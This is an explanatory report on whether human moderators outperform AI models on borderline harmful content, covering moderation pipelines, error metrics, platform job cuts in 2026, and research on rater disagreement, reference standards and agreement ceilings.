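# Do human reviewers add value over AI models in judging borderline harmful content?

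## How content is reviewed, and the argument for keeping people

Content moderation means deciding whether what people post online breaks a platform's rules, and what to do when it does. Social networks, video sites and forums all do it, as do companies that run AI chatbots, which must decide when a conversation has turned into, for example, help with a weapon or encouragement of self-harm. Most of these decisions are easy, such as allowing a holiday photograph or removing a thousand identical adverts for fake sunglasses. Borderline cases are harder. These are cases where informed reviewers who know the rule still disagree, or where the right decision depends on context they may not have. For example, a threat between friends may be a joke, and a photograph of a massacre may have been posted as evidence or as a boast.

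Platforms have traditionally sent borderline cases to people. General AI models can now apply a written rule to a post in seconds, and some of the largest companies have begun to give them work that paid reviewers used to do. Whether people add anything beyond what the models provide depends partly on the stage at which the reviewers work.

### One post, from upload to appeal

Suppose a user posts a still from an armed group's recruitment video, with the caption "great benefits, apparently". The platform's rule forbids praise of terrorist organisations but allows news reporting, condemnation and satire. Users see a short public version of the rule, while moderators usually work from a longer internal one with definitions, worked examples and exceptions.

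Automated detection comes first. Software compares any images in the post with a database of known forbidden material, and a classifier (a model trained on labelled examples) scores the post for each kind of harm, typically between 0 and 1. The platform sets thresholds to turn these scores into actions. To use invented figures, it might remove everything above 0.95, leave everything below 0.4 alone, and queue the rest for human review. Real thresholds differ by type of harm and often by language, and companies seldom publish them.

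The recruitment image scores 0.7, because most similar images in the training data came from sincere supporters, and it joins the queue. Posts that users report also join the queue. The platform usually sorts it so that reviewers see severe or fast-spreading items first.

A moderator opens the post and sees the image, the caption and perhaps a little of the account's history. The moderator then decides which rule applies, if any, and picks an action. Instead of removing the post, the moderator may be able to add a warning screen, restrict it to adults, limit how widely it spreads or leave it as it is. Here the moderator thinks the caption is sincere and removes the post.

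The user can appeal. A second reviewer or a model then looks at the post again and may restore it. If the meaning is still in doubt, or the stakes were high from the start, the post goes to specialists who know the armed group, speak the user's dialect or handle reports to the police, though few posts reach them.

### The people and the models

Professional moderators are paid and trained, often by an outside contractor, to apply a platform's rules. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has for years combined automated detection with moderators from firms such as Accenture (Bloomberg Law, *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI*, 2026). Lynda Ouazar, a former TikTok moderator, told Elton (*TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, 2026) that the material she had to look at included pornography, terrorist content, child sexual exploitation and self-harm.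 Some reviewers can blur an image or drain its colour to soften the effect, though RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) mentions an Australian study that questioned whether this helps. Sparing people such grim work is a reason to automate, whatever the effect on accuracy.

Volunteer moderators are unpaid members of an online community, such as a forum on Reddit, who enforce its rules. Unlike a contractor on another continent, they tend to know the community's jokes and feuds. Crowd reviewers are ordinary users or paid online workers whose judgments a platform or researcher combines, so that no single person decides the outcome.

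The oldest automated tool is the keyword filter, which blocks or flags posts containing listed words. It cannot distinguish a threat from a victim's complaint that quotes the threat. A classifier does better because it learns from whole examples, but when the rule changes, someone usually has to label new examples and retrain it. A language-model moderator is a general AI model that receives the written rule with the content and returns a decision, so the platform can change the rule by editing the text.

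That flexibility matters for borderline cases. Heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which relays Financial Times reporting, says that Meta's earlier machine-learning tools sometimes struggled with satire and with shifts in everyday language. It also reports that Meta trained its language models partly on past decisions by human reviewers in appeals. The models have therefore learned some of their judgment from the people whose work they are taking over, and may have learned those people's habitual mistakes too.

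### Counting the mistakes

A human or automated reviewer can take down content that the rule allows (a false removal) or leave up content that the rule forbids (a missed violation). How often each error happens depends heavily on how rare violations are.

Take 1,000,000 posts, of which 1% violate a rule. A classifier catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 2% of everything else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
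|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Violating posts | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Allowed posts | 19,800 | 970,200 | 990,000 |
| All posts | 28,800 | 971,200 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of real violations that the classifier catches, here 90%. Precision is the share of its flags that are real violations, here 9,000 out of 28,800, or about 31%. If the platform removed everything flagged, more than two in three removals would be mistakes. If it sent every flag to human reviewers, they would spend most of their time on posts that broke no rule.

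Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, does not show this. The classifier judges 97.9% of the posts correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would judge 99% correctly.

Researchers often combine precision and recall into one figure, F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 here is about 0.46. It falls when either precision or recall is low, which makes it harder to inflate than accuracy, but it gives false removals and missed violations equal weight. If the platform raises its threshold so that the classifier catches only 60% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of allowed posts, precision rises to about 86% and F1 to about 0.71. But the classifier then misses 4,000 violations instead of 1,000. That may be a good trade-off for spam, but it would be a terrible one for child abuse material.

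Test results need to be read with the same care. The original classifier, unchanged, has a precision of about 98% on a test set in which half the posts violate the rule, because there are fewer innocent posts for it to flag. All of these measures also require a reference standard, a set of answers for scoring each decision as right or wrong. This is fairly easy to produce for the sunglasses adverts, but for the recruitment still, somebody has to decide what the caption meant before anyone can score the moderator.

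### Why the question is pressing in 2026

Companies have long used automation in moderation, but they now think they can automate more of the remaining human work. In 2020, a month into the pandemic, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued that the automated moderation then spreading across platforms should be temporary, transparent and easy to appeal. Two of its staff returned to the subject in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026).

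Meta (2026) announced in March that it would rely less on outside moderation firms over the next few years and introduce more advanced AI systems once they consistently outperformed its existing methods. It planned to use these systems for repetitive review of graphic content and against drug sales and scams, where offenders keep changing tactics. People would still make the "most complex, high-impact decisions", such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement.

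Heise reported that language models had already replaced half of all human review requests at Meta when the Financial Times investigated, and that Meta planned for them to handle 90% of moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year. The newspaper's sources said the main motive was to help pay for Meta's AI investments. Meta denies this and says the aim is better quality, citing internal tests in which the models made fewer errors than people. Some employees complained that the rollout was too fast and that the company lacked good measures of the models' performance, which Meta also disputes.

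Contractors have felt the effects first. In April 2026 Covalen, an Irish firm that moderates content and provides AI training services for Meta, put about 700 Dublin jobs at risk. Eurofound's *Covalen, Internal restructuring in Ireland* (2026), a factsheet from the EU agency that studies work, links the decision to Meta's move away from outside suppliers. The Journal, an Irish news site, put the total at 720 and reported that over 500 of those jobs were in AI annotation, the labelling of data for models, which leaves fewer than 220 in moderation, quality analysis and management together. Telus International made a larger cut in 2025, laying off 2,062 workers in Barcelona after its moderation contract with Meta ended. A Spanish union has since asked a court to cancel those redundancies, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026).

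TikTok also announced plans on 1 July 2026 to eliminate 667 posts in Ireland, the Mediapart journalist Dan Israel reported in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (2026). It planned to create 320 new posts, for a net loss of about 300, according to The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026). Five weeks later, news came that TikTok was closing its Nashville office and laying off 250 employees, including moderation staff (Hutchinson, *TikTok shutters Nashville office, lays off 250 employees*, 2026).

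TikTok's job cuts probably involve less transfer of judgment from people to models than the headline numbers suggest, though the company's own accounts vary. Eurofound's *TikTok, Internal restructuring in Ireland* (2026) reports that the company's plan there included AI tools and automation. When asked about the Singapore cuts, TikTok spoke of centralising staff in key hubs and did not attribute the cuts to AI moderation, according to The Straits Times's *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026). Some work is changing location. The Irish Examiner's *TikTok considers 300 more job cuts in Ireland* (2026) reports that an email to Dublin staff raised the possibility of consolidating quality checks in other regional hubs.

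TikTok's removal figures also need careful interpretation. It took down more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026, over 97% of them through automated detection, according to company figures cited in Elton's article. The rest could still be as many as 5.6 million videos. More important, the percentage covers only removals, so it excludes videos that a moderator reviewed and rightly left up. In a borderline case, that decision may be the moderator's entire contribution.

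Meta says it reserves complex decisions for people, and TikTok told the trade publication Net Influencer that it was moving resources from frontline tasks to "judgment-based" and specialised positions. But in an open letter that Israel quotes, the union representing TikTok's Dublin staff listed among the threatened posts the specialists who write the rules, the experts in particular languages and markets who understand local context, and the staff who deal with child abuse material and violent extremism. If the union is right, some of the cuts fall on the people a platform would want to consult about a borderline case.

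### The argument for human review

The idea that people should handle the hard cases sounds like common sense, and it is easy to miss how much it assumes. Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Borderline cases have better and worse answers.
2. People reach the better answers more often than models do.
3. Routing, the choice of which items a model decides alone and which go to a person, sends people the cases where they have this advantage.
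4. People then judge those cases independently of the model.

So human review adds value.

If borderline cases had no better or worse answers, replacing a moderator with a model might change the outcome for the user who posted the recruitment still, but nobody could call the new outcome less accurate. If they do have better answers, moderators and models have to be compared on those cases specifically. A model could be more accurate than moderators across a million ordinary posts but less accurate on the few thousand that depend on irony or local slang, or the reverse. The comparison also depends on which people do the reviewing, since "human review" covers both a contractor working through a queue and a specialist with an hour to spare and a native command of the language.

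How posts are routed to human reviewers deserves more attention than it gets. A threshold system selects posts with middling classifier scores, but these are not necessarily the posts that informed people would find difficult. If the recruitment still had scored 0.97, the platform would have removed it before anyone read the caption. A threat in coded language might score 0.05 and never reach a moderator unless a user reported it. Meta's plan to keep people on account appeals and police reports selects cases partly by how serious they are, and serious cases can be easy to judge.

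Even when the right post reaches the right person, that person's judgment may not be independent of the model's. Moderators may see the model's score or suggested decision, and they usually know that the post was flagged. This can lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. A moderator who always accepted the model's suggestion would add cost and delay without changing any decisions.

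Human review could still improve decisions even if the argument fails. A moderator who is less accurate than the model overall may make different mistakes, so the two together may do better than either alone if the platform can tell which one to trust in each case. Researchers call this complementarity.

Others would keep people in the process even if models gave better answers in all kinds of cases. Someone who loses an account, and perhaps their livelihood, may be entitled to a hearing with a person who can explain the decision and take responsibility for it. A lower error rate alone would not provide this, because the entitlement concerns how a platform treats its users.

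## What makes a case borderline, and whether it has a right answer

The argument for human review starts from the premise that borderline cases have better and worse answers. Whether they do depends on what makes them borderline, and people use "borderline" to mean at least four different things.

### Four meanings of "borderline"

A case can be borderline because the rule is unclear. *Content Moderation by LLM* (Huang, 2024) uses a Facebook decision to explain how hard cases arise. Facebook removed a quotation wrongly attributed to Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, under a rule against supporting or praising dangerous individuals. The rule gave no examples of "support" or "praise" and no list of the people it covered, so even a careful moderator would have had to guess. The Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that reviews some of Meta's decisions, found the rule too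 vague.

In other cases the rule is clear but the reviewer lacks context. Huang's example is the sentence "William is such a Cheesehead". An American may read "Cheesehead" as a fond name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers, an American football team, while a Dutch reader may recognise a slur from the Second World War. Knowing who wrote the sentence, and to whom, would probably show which meaning was intended.

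More context does not help when two values conflict. Facebook removed the "Napalm Girl" photograph, which shows a naked child fleeing an attack in the Vietnam War, because its rules prohibited child nudity. It later restored the photograph for its journalistic and historical importance. People agreed on what the photograph showed but disagreed about whether a rule that protects children should apply to a record of how a war harmed them.

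Finally, a post may be borderline only in the sense that a classifier scores it near the threshold for removal. The post itself may be easy to judge.

Three invented posts show how much these meanings can differ. Suppose a gay man greets his friends online with a slur that gay people have reclaimed. A classifier trained mostly on abusive uses of the word might score the greeting 0.98, high enough for automatic removal. Yet reviewers who saw it could well disagree with each other, because the rule may permit slurs people use about themselves without explaining how a moderator should establish who is speaking. The message "I'm going to kill you", sent after a lost card game, might also score very high, but anyone who read the previous ten messages would find it easy to judge. Finally, suppose a journalist posts a threat she has received, with the caption "this is what I get for covering the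 council". Her post might score 0.6, because the text is half threat and half complaint, and so go to human review. A moderator whose rules allow people to condemn threats would need about five seconds to decide.

There is evidence that real classifiers can be confident where people are divided. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 posts, each labelled by three crowd reviewers as hate speech, offensive or normal. The reviewers disagreed on 48.7% of the posts in the training set. In the test set they disagreed on 950 posts, and for 405 of those they differed only over whether the post was hateful or merely offensive. Muhumuza and colleagues trained a classifier on the majority labels. When it got one of those 405 posts wrong, its average confidence was 0.71, whereas a model that gave the two labels equal probability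 would have been near 0.5.

Disagreement among several models may identify hard cases better than one classifier's score. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 language models, 165 crowd workers and three doctoral students classify 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. The models disagreed with one another mainly on texts that the students also disagreed on. These were political texts, not harmful posts, and the three students were the researchers themselves, so the method still needs to be tested on a real moderation queue.

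### Why reviewers disagree

Researchers usually look for borderline content by checking where raters, the people who label content for a study or a training set, disagree. But raters disagree for many reasons, some of which have little to do with the content. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) surveys research on toxic comments and sorts the reasons into differences among raters, difficulties in the comments, unclear instructions and chance.

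Raters differ in their knowledge and working habits as well as their opinions. Some misstate where they live to qualify for better-paid work, then misunderstand local expressions. Others skim for swear words. Comments are also harder to judge when they mix languages, disguise an insult with odd spelling or bury one abusive sentence in a long text. Raters repeatedly disagree about quotation. Some mark any comment that repeats abuse as toxic, while others make allowance for a writer who quotes abuse to object to it. Instructions often leave out the surrounding conversation, so each rater imagines a different one. A rater may also click the wrong button or answer differently on another day.

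Zhang and colleagues call disagreement reducible if it shrinks when raters get more context, expertise or time, and irreducible if it remains however much help they get. A platform can lessen reducible disagreement by rewriting the instructions or finding a reviewer who speaks the dialect. When disagreement is irreducible, an extra reviewer only adds another opinion. A platform cannot tell the two kinds apart from the votes alone, because a two-to-one split looks the same whether the dissenter was tired or had a principled objection.

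HateXplain allows a partial check, because its raters also highlighted the words that justified their labels. Muhumuza and colleagues looked at pairs in which one rater chose "hateful" and the other chose "offensive". In 58.2% of these pairs, more than half of the words highlighted by either rater were highlighted by both. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels. Careless reading doesn't explain this well. The raters seem to have noticed the same things but drawn the line in different places, though the data cannot show whether the difference came from culture or personal habit.

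### Disputes among Reddit moderators

Unlike crowd raters, volunteer moderators look after a community and live with the results of their decisions. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) studied five years of moderation logs from 24 Reddit communities that had chosen to publish them. The logs contain 4,272,178 decisions to approve or remove content, 56% made by people and the rest by bots.

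The researchers counted a case as disputed if at least two moderators had taken opposite actions on it. Disputed cases contained 13.5% of all actions. In 87% of disputes, a bot acted first and a person acted last, and in 93% of those the person directly approved what the bot had removed. Often the bot was a crude keyword filter. One removed a commenter's joke about being a "europoor" because the word was on a list meant to catch racism. Another, meant to catch transgender topics, removed a comment containing "entrenched" because it matched the letters "tren".

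The 87% figure is hard to reconcile with another in the same study. Disputes among people alone account for 54% of the actions in disputed cases, yet only 7.8% of disputes both began and ended with a person. Both can be true only if disputes among people contained, on average, about fourteen times as many actions as disputes involving a bot. The exact share is therefore doubtful, but bots clearly tend to remove too much, since 95% of their opening moves in disputes were removals, compared with 31% of people's.

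Disputes did involve some kinds of rule more than others. Trolling made up almost 10% of disputed cases and 5% of undisputed ones, and harassment and brigading (when users of one community descend on another to disrupt it) were also more common among the disputes. Formatting rules seldom caused disputes. Moderators who reversed someone else's decision had, on average, been moderators for 51 days longer than the person they reversed. Alipour and colleagues see this as experts correcting less experienced peers, but 51 days is a small difference among moderators whose start dates span more than a decade.

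To estimate how difficult the cases were, the researchers used a measure called pointwise V-information, or PVI. They trained RoBERTa, a fairly small language model, to predict the final action from the text of the comment, then calculated for each case:

PVI = log₂ P(final action, given the comment) − log₂ P(final action, without seeing the comment)

Half the cases in the sample ended in removal, so the second probability is about 0.5 and its base-2 logarithm is −1. If the model reads a comment and assigns a probability of 0.8 to the moderators' final action, the PVI is log₂ 0.8 + 1, or about 0.68. If reading the comment leaves the probability at 0.5, the PVI is 0. If the comment misleads the model and the probability falls to 0.2, the PVI is about −1.32. A high PVI therefore indicates an easy text.

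Disputes among people had lower PVI, which indicates harder cases, than cases that one or more people had decided without a dispute. The most common kind of dispute was a person correcting a bot's obvious mistake, and these cases were easier than the undisputed ones, with higher PVI.

A low PVI does not show that a case calls for fine judgment, however. In one comment in the study, the writer said they had doubts at first but that something turned out to be "a good experiment". Moderators disagreed over the comment and finally removed it. Its PVI was −2.89, meaning the model gave removal a probability of about 7%. Readers could not have guessed the outcome from the comment's text, because whatever bothered the moderators lay outside it. Almost 40% of the comments in the logs were there because moderators had put a whole thread under review, which has little to do with any one comment's wording.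 Undisputed cases involving bots were also about as hard to predict as disputes among people.

The same caution applies to the study's test of six language models. Each model received one comment, along with the community's name, description and rules, and had to approve or remove the comment. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for approvals and removals.

| Model | Undisputed, people only | Undisputed, with a bot | Person corrected a bot | People disagreed |
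|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 70B | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Llama 8B | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

All six models did worse where people had disagreed. But they did badly even on undisputed cases, given that tossing a coin would yield a macro-F1 of about 0.5 when approvals and removals are equally common, as they roughly were here. Size made almost no difference on those cases, with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen scoring within 0.01 of the 70-billion-parameter Llama. One would expect this if the models lacked necessary information. They were not given the thread or the user's history, which a moderator could look up.

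Alipour and colleagues conclude that disputed cases are intrinsically hard and that better models may not be enough. Their difficulty measure is not enough to support this conclusion, because RoBERTa also saw only the comment. The models were also small or inexpensive, none newer than 2025, and far behind the best available in late 2026. The communities were mostly political or controversial, such as r/conspiracy and r/socialism, and the logs stop at the end of November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. The study shows that volunteers often disagree and that keyword filters need correcting, but it is much weaker evidence of how a strong model would do with the same context as a moderator.

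Another problem with the scores is that Alipour and colleagues treated the last action in each case as the correct one. That is reasonable when a person overrules a keyword filter that flagged "entrenched". But when two experienced moderators disagree, the last action may only show who looked at the comment later or who was willing to keep arguing.

### Choosing the reference standard

Any study that compares people with models has to pick a set of answers to treat as correct, and each of the usual choices can fail on borderline cases. If a gay man greets his friends with a reclaimed slur, a policy specialist might read the rule and allow the post. A majority of crowd reviewers might vote to remove it because they don't recognise the usage. The platform's final action might be removal because the man never appealed. Other gay users, whom the slur normally targets, might see nothing wrong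 with the post or might disagree among themselves.

Experts also disagree, which weakens the case for using their reading of the rule as the standard, even though applying the rule is what moderators are supposed to do. Sang and Stanton (2021), in *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, cite earlier research in which pairs of expert moderators reached a kappa of only 0.46, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. What counts as the rule is not always obvious either. In one case that Huang describes, Facebook removed a comment that called another user a "cowardly bot", because its standards prohibited that kind of attack on someone's character. The Oversight Board agreed that the removal followed the written standards but overturned it because it conflicted with Facebook's stated values and with human rights law. Whether a model that applied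 the standards to the letter was right would therefore depend on which expert reading it was judged against.

Majority vote is easy and common, but it treats a two-to-one decision the same as a unanimous one and can let a majority outvote the people who know most about a remark. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) proposed that developers choose openly whose views should count. For instance, they could give women and Black people central places on a "jury" that judges online abuse, because they are often its targets. The system learns to predict how each rater would label a comment, then reports the verdict of the chosen jury. When practitioners picked their own juries, 14% of the classifications changed. This method makes the choice of whose views count visible, but it does not settle who speaks for a group, and the targets of abuse are not necessarily the best at interpreting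 a platform's rule.

Much also depends on what raters were asked to do. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive annotation, in which raters give their own view of a post, from prescriptive annotation, in which they apply a written rule regardless of their own view. The researchers randomly divided 60 people into three groups and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

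| What the group received | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---:|---:|
| A question about their personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about the criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| The same question about the criteria, with a short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The short definition did not help. People given only that definition seem to have relied on their own opinions, since they disagreed about much the same posts as the group asked for their opinions. Detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement, so much of what looks like deep moral conflict over hate speech may come from asking people a vague question. The experiment was small, though. High agreement is also evidence only that a guideline is clear, since twenty people can faithfully apply the same bad one.

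Comparisons between people and models depend on what the dataset's labels record. If they record what raters personally felt, a model that applies a platform's written policy will be marked wrong whenever the policy departs from popular feeling. If they record how trained people applied a policy, a model that has absorbed popular feeling will be marked wrong in those cases instead. Researchers can also learn more from each label than they usually do if raters note which guideline each decision rests on, as *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) recommends. Then, when two raters disagree, a researcher can see whether they understood the post differently or relied on different parts of the rule.

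### The agreement ceiling

Even with a sensible reference standard, disagreement among people limits how well anyone can score, in a way that favours models.

Suppose 60% of qualified reviewers would remove a certain post and 40% would leave it up. A system that always gives the majority answer removes it, and so agrees with a randomly chosen reviewer 60% of the time. Two randomly chosen reviewers both remove the post with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and both leave it up with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so they agree 52% of the time. The system agrees with reviewers more often than they agree with each other only because it never takes the minority side.

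In general, if a share *p* of reviewers holds the majority view, the system agrees with a random reviewer at rate *p*, and two random reviewers agree with each other at rate *p*² + (1 − *p*)². The difference is (2*p* − 1)(1 − *p*), which is zero when reviewers are evenly split or unanimous and largest when three-quarters of them hold the majority view.

| Share holding the majority view | Majority-answer system agrees with a random reviewer | Two random reviewers agree |
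|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 60% | 52% |
| 75% | 75% | 62.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Many studies score everyone against the majority label. On the 60–40 post, this makes the system right 100% of the time and the average reviewer right 60% of the time. A headline could truthfully report that the system beat the reviewers by 40 points, although the system has no information about the post that the reviewers lack. This matters in practice because, as *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) points out, training pushes language models towards the majority label.

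The model's lead may still be useful because a system that always gives the same answer is more consistent than one reviewer chosen at random, whose decision can depend on who is chosen. But a platform could get much of that consistency by taking the majority view of several reviewers. A fair test of judgment, as opposed to consistency, would compare the model with such a panel, or score both against something other than a vote.

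Statistical tests for replacing people with models have the same problem. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) introduced a test of whether a model can replace human raters, which requires the same people to have labelled every item. *AltRA-Test* (2026) drops that requirement. It repeatedly draws a panel of human labels for each item, swaps one of them for the model's label, and checks that agreement within the panel does not get meaningfully worse. Models pass in about half of the real-world set-ups, depending mainly on the task. But on the 60–40 post, a model that always gave the majority answer would raise the panel's agreement. A model can therefore pass by agreeing with the people it would replace, without judging better than they do.

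### Measuring the ceiling

By 2021, classifiers for toxic comments were scoring about 0.95 on ROC AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random toxic comment higher than a random harmless one, yet users still found their decisions poor. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) argued in *The Disagreement Deconvolution* that the tests compared each decision with a single majority label and so ignored everyone who disagreed with that label. They wanted to measure the share of people who would agree with each decision instead.

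Counting the raw votes would be too pessimistic, because some votes are slips. The researchers estimated how many from comments that the same rater had labelled more than once. When the vote on a comment was close to 60–40, raters contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time. If each answer has a probability *f* of departing from the rater's settled view, two answers differ when exactly one departs, so 2*f*(1 − *f*) = 0.291 and *f* is about 0.176.

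For a comment that six raters called toxic and four did not, the method estimates that 54% of the votes are settled judgments that it is toxic, 28% are settled judgments that it is not, and 18% are slips. Without the slips, about two-thirds of the votes are for "toxic", so the comment is a little less divisive than it looked, but people still disagree about it. Finally, the method scores the classifier against each rater's settled view instead of against one label.

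Gordon and colleagues applied this correction to 1.8 million comments collected by Jigsaw, a unit of Google. A hypothetical classifier that predicted every majority label perfectly fell from 1.0 on the usual test to 0.73, and a real neural network fell from 0.97 to 0.73. By this measure, the network was already about as good as any predictor of majority opinion could be, and no such predictor could reach roughly the top quarter of the scale. The correction hardly affected a task in which people chose the meaning of an ambiguous word, where the perfect predictor was still 99.7% accurate.

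The ceiling depends on the method's assumptions. A different way of estimating slips gave 0.81 instead of 0.73 for the toxicity task. The method also assumes that a rater who leans towards "toxic" would object to the opposite decision, although some would accept either. The ceiling applies only to the question raters answered, which was whether a comment was toxic. It would probably be higher if raters had a detailed rule like the one Röttger and colleagues gave their guided group.

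*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) calculates upper limits on how well emotion labels can be predicted, and corrects an error that arises when each item has only a few raters. Muhumuza and colleagues trained classifiers on the full distribution of raters' votes, or on each rater's labels separately. Neither approach improved accuracy on posts that had divided the raters, although the classifiers trained on separate labels were less confident when they were wrong.

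In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) challenge the assumption that every item has one correct label. Raters who find both yes and no reasonable still have to pick one, and people and models may make that choice differently. The researchers therefore propose asking raters to select every answer they find reasonable. They compared five commercial models as judges of toxicity. The model that the usual validation method ranked best performed 34% worse than the one they would have chosen after allowing for several reasonable answers. So the choice of reference standard can change which model a company uses, as well as how good the model appears.

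### Cases without a right answer

Huang goes further and argues that accuracy is the wrong aim for hard cases. People reasonably disagree about moral questions, and a global platform that enforced one correct answer would impose one set of values on everybody. Huang points to the US Supreme Court, which decided 43 free-speech cases in the twenty years to June 2024. Judges dissented in 26 of them, and seven were decided by five votes to four. If the most senior judges cannot agree, it seems odd to expect a moderator or a model to be "accurate". Huang argues that platforms should instead give good reasons for their decisions and let users take part in the process. Sang and Stanton reach a related conclusion from psychology. Readers judging hate speech have to infer meanings beyond the dictionary sense of the words. Because they draw on different experience to do this, a single acceptable label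 may not exist.

The Supreme Court comparison is weaker than it seems, because the court mostly hears cases that have already divided lower courts. Its dissents are therefore poor evidence of how often the law has an answer. More importantly, people can keep disagreeing about a question that has a right answer because some of them have missed it. A judge who dissents thinks the majority has done this, and writes an opinion to show where it got the law wrong.

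Whether a borderline case has a right answer depends on the kind of case. It does have one when the case is borderline because context is missing. The user who posted the recruitment still with the caption "great benefits, apparently" either meant it as a joke or did not, and a reviewer who guesses wrong has made an ordinary mistake. There is a right answer even if it is impossible to find out, though that would limit how well anyone can measure reviewers' accuracy. In these cases, a human advantage may also come from having more information. If a moderator does better because she can see the user's earlier posts, the platform could show those posts to a model.

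Where a rule is unclear, a case may have no settled answer until somebody with authority over the rule decides it. Some readings are still better than others, because they fit the rule's wording, its purpose and earlier decisions. When Nakamura and colleagues clarified an underspecified set of instructions, agreement rose both among people and between people and models. They object to treating human labels as the truth whenever a model differs, since the instructions may be at fault. A disputed case under an unclear rule is often more useful as a reason to fix the rule than as a test of who reads it best.

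The assumption that a borderline case has a right answer is weakest when informed people understand the facts and the rule but weigh the values differently. Even then, some answers are plainly wrong, such as removing the "Napalm Girl" photograph as spam, and a warning screen might be better than either deleting the photograph or showing it to everyone without one. When two answers are both defensible, an accuracy score mainly reflects whose values the reference standard contains, so matching that standard is weak evidence of good judgment by a moderator or a model. Whichever value should take priority, a platform makes a mistake if it removes the photograph from one user's page but leaves it on another's.

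## Whether people and models decide the same content the same way

Consistency is easier to measure than accuracy because it doesn't require knowing the correct decision. Researchers can give the same post to several reviewers or models, or to the same one twice, and compare the decisions.

### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two reviewers make the same decision. It flatters reviewers when violations are rare, because two people who approve nearly everything will agree on nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

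κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers each remove 10% of posts and agree on 88% of them. If they had picked their removals at random, both would have removed 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of posts and both would have kept 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. Chance agreement is therefore 82%, and kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33. Kappa is so low because, out of 100 posts, both reviewers remove only 4 of the 16 that at least one of them removes. Each removes another 6 that the other keeps, and both keep the remaining 84.

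Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For these two reviewers, alpha is 0.34. Its advantage is that it allows any number of raters, missing answers and ordered scales such as "toxic" and "very toxic". Fleiss' kappa is another measure for more than two raters. Krippendorff recommended an alpha of at least 0.8, and 0.67 as the minimum for tentative conclusions, according to *Inconsistencies in Classification of Online News Articles* (2026). Many researchers are more lenient and call anything from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate".

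Kappa also depends on how common violations are. If the two reviewers had each removed half the posts and still agreed on 88%, kappa would have been 0.76. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) gives a hypothetical example in which one rater finds a single hateful post among 100 and the other finds none, so they agree 99% of the time but their kappa is 0. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), raters of tweets agreed more than 97% of the time about both scams and adult content, but kappa averaged 0.25 across languages for scams and 0.71 for adult content. Kappas from different collections of posts are therefore only loosely comparable.

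### How often people agree

Published agreement figures for toxicity and hate speech mostly fall between about 0.25 and 0.5, though *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) found values from 0.19 to 0.98. According to the paper, complicated labelling schemes usually produce lower agreement than a yes-or-no question.

*Modeling Subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in Toxic Comment Identification* (Dutta, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) lists several earlier results on agreement between raters. Raters of Wikipedia discussion comments reached an alpha of 0.5, researchers who already knew the definition of hate speech reached 0.38, and raters using a four-point toxicity scale for tweets reached a kappa of 0.25. The paper then compares raters, including ten people experienced in labelling subjective material, on public comments from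 several years. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha.

| Raters | Toxicity | Insult | Threat |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Crowd reviewers, 2017 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| General pool, 2022 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Six raters with at least five years' experience | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Four raters with one year's experience | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

The experienced raters agreed far more than the larger pools about threats, but the difference was less clear for toxicity in general. Those with the longest experience agreed less than those with a single year. The comparison with the larger pools is rough because the experienced raters saw only 50 comments, chosen to cover different levels of earlier disagreement.

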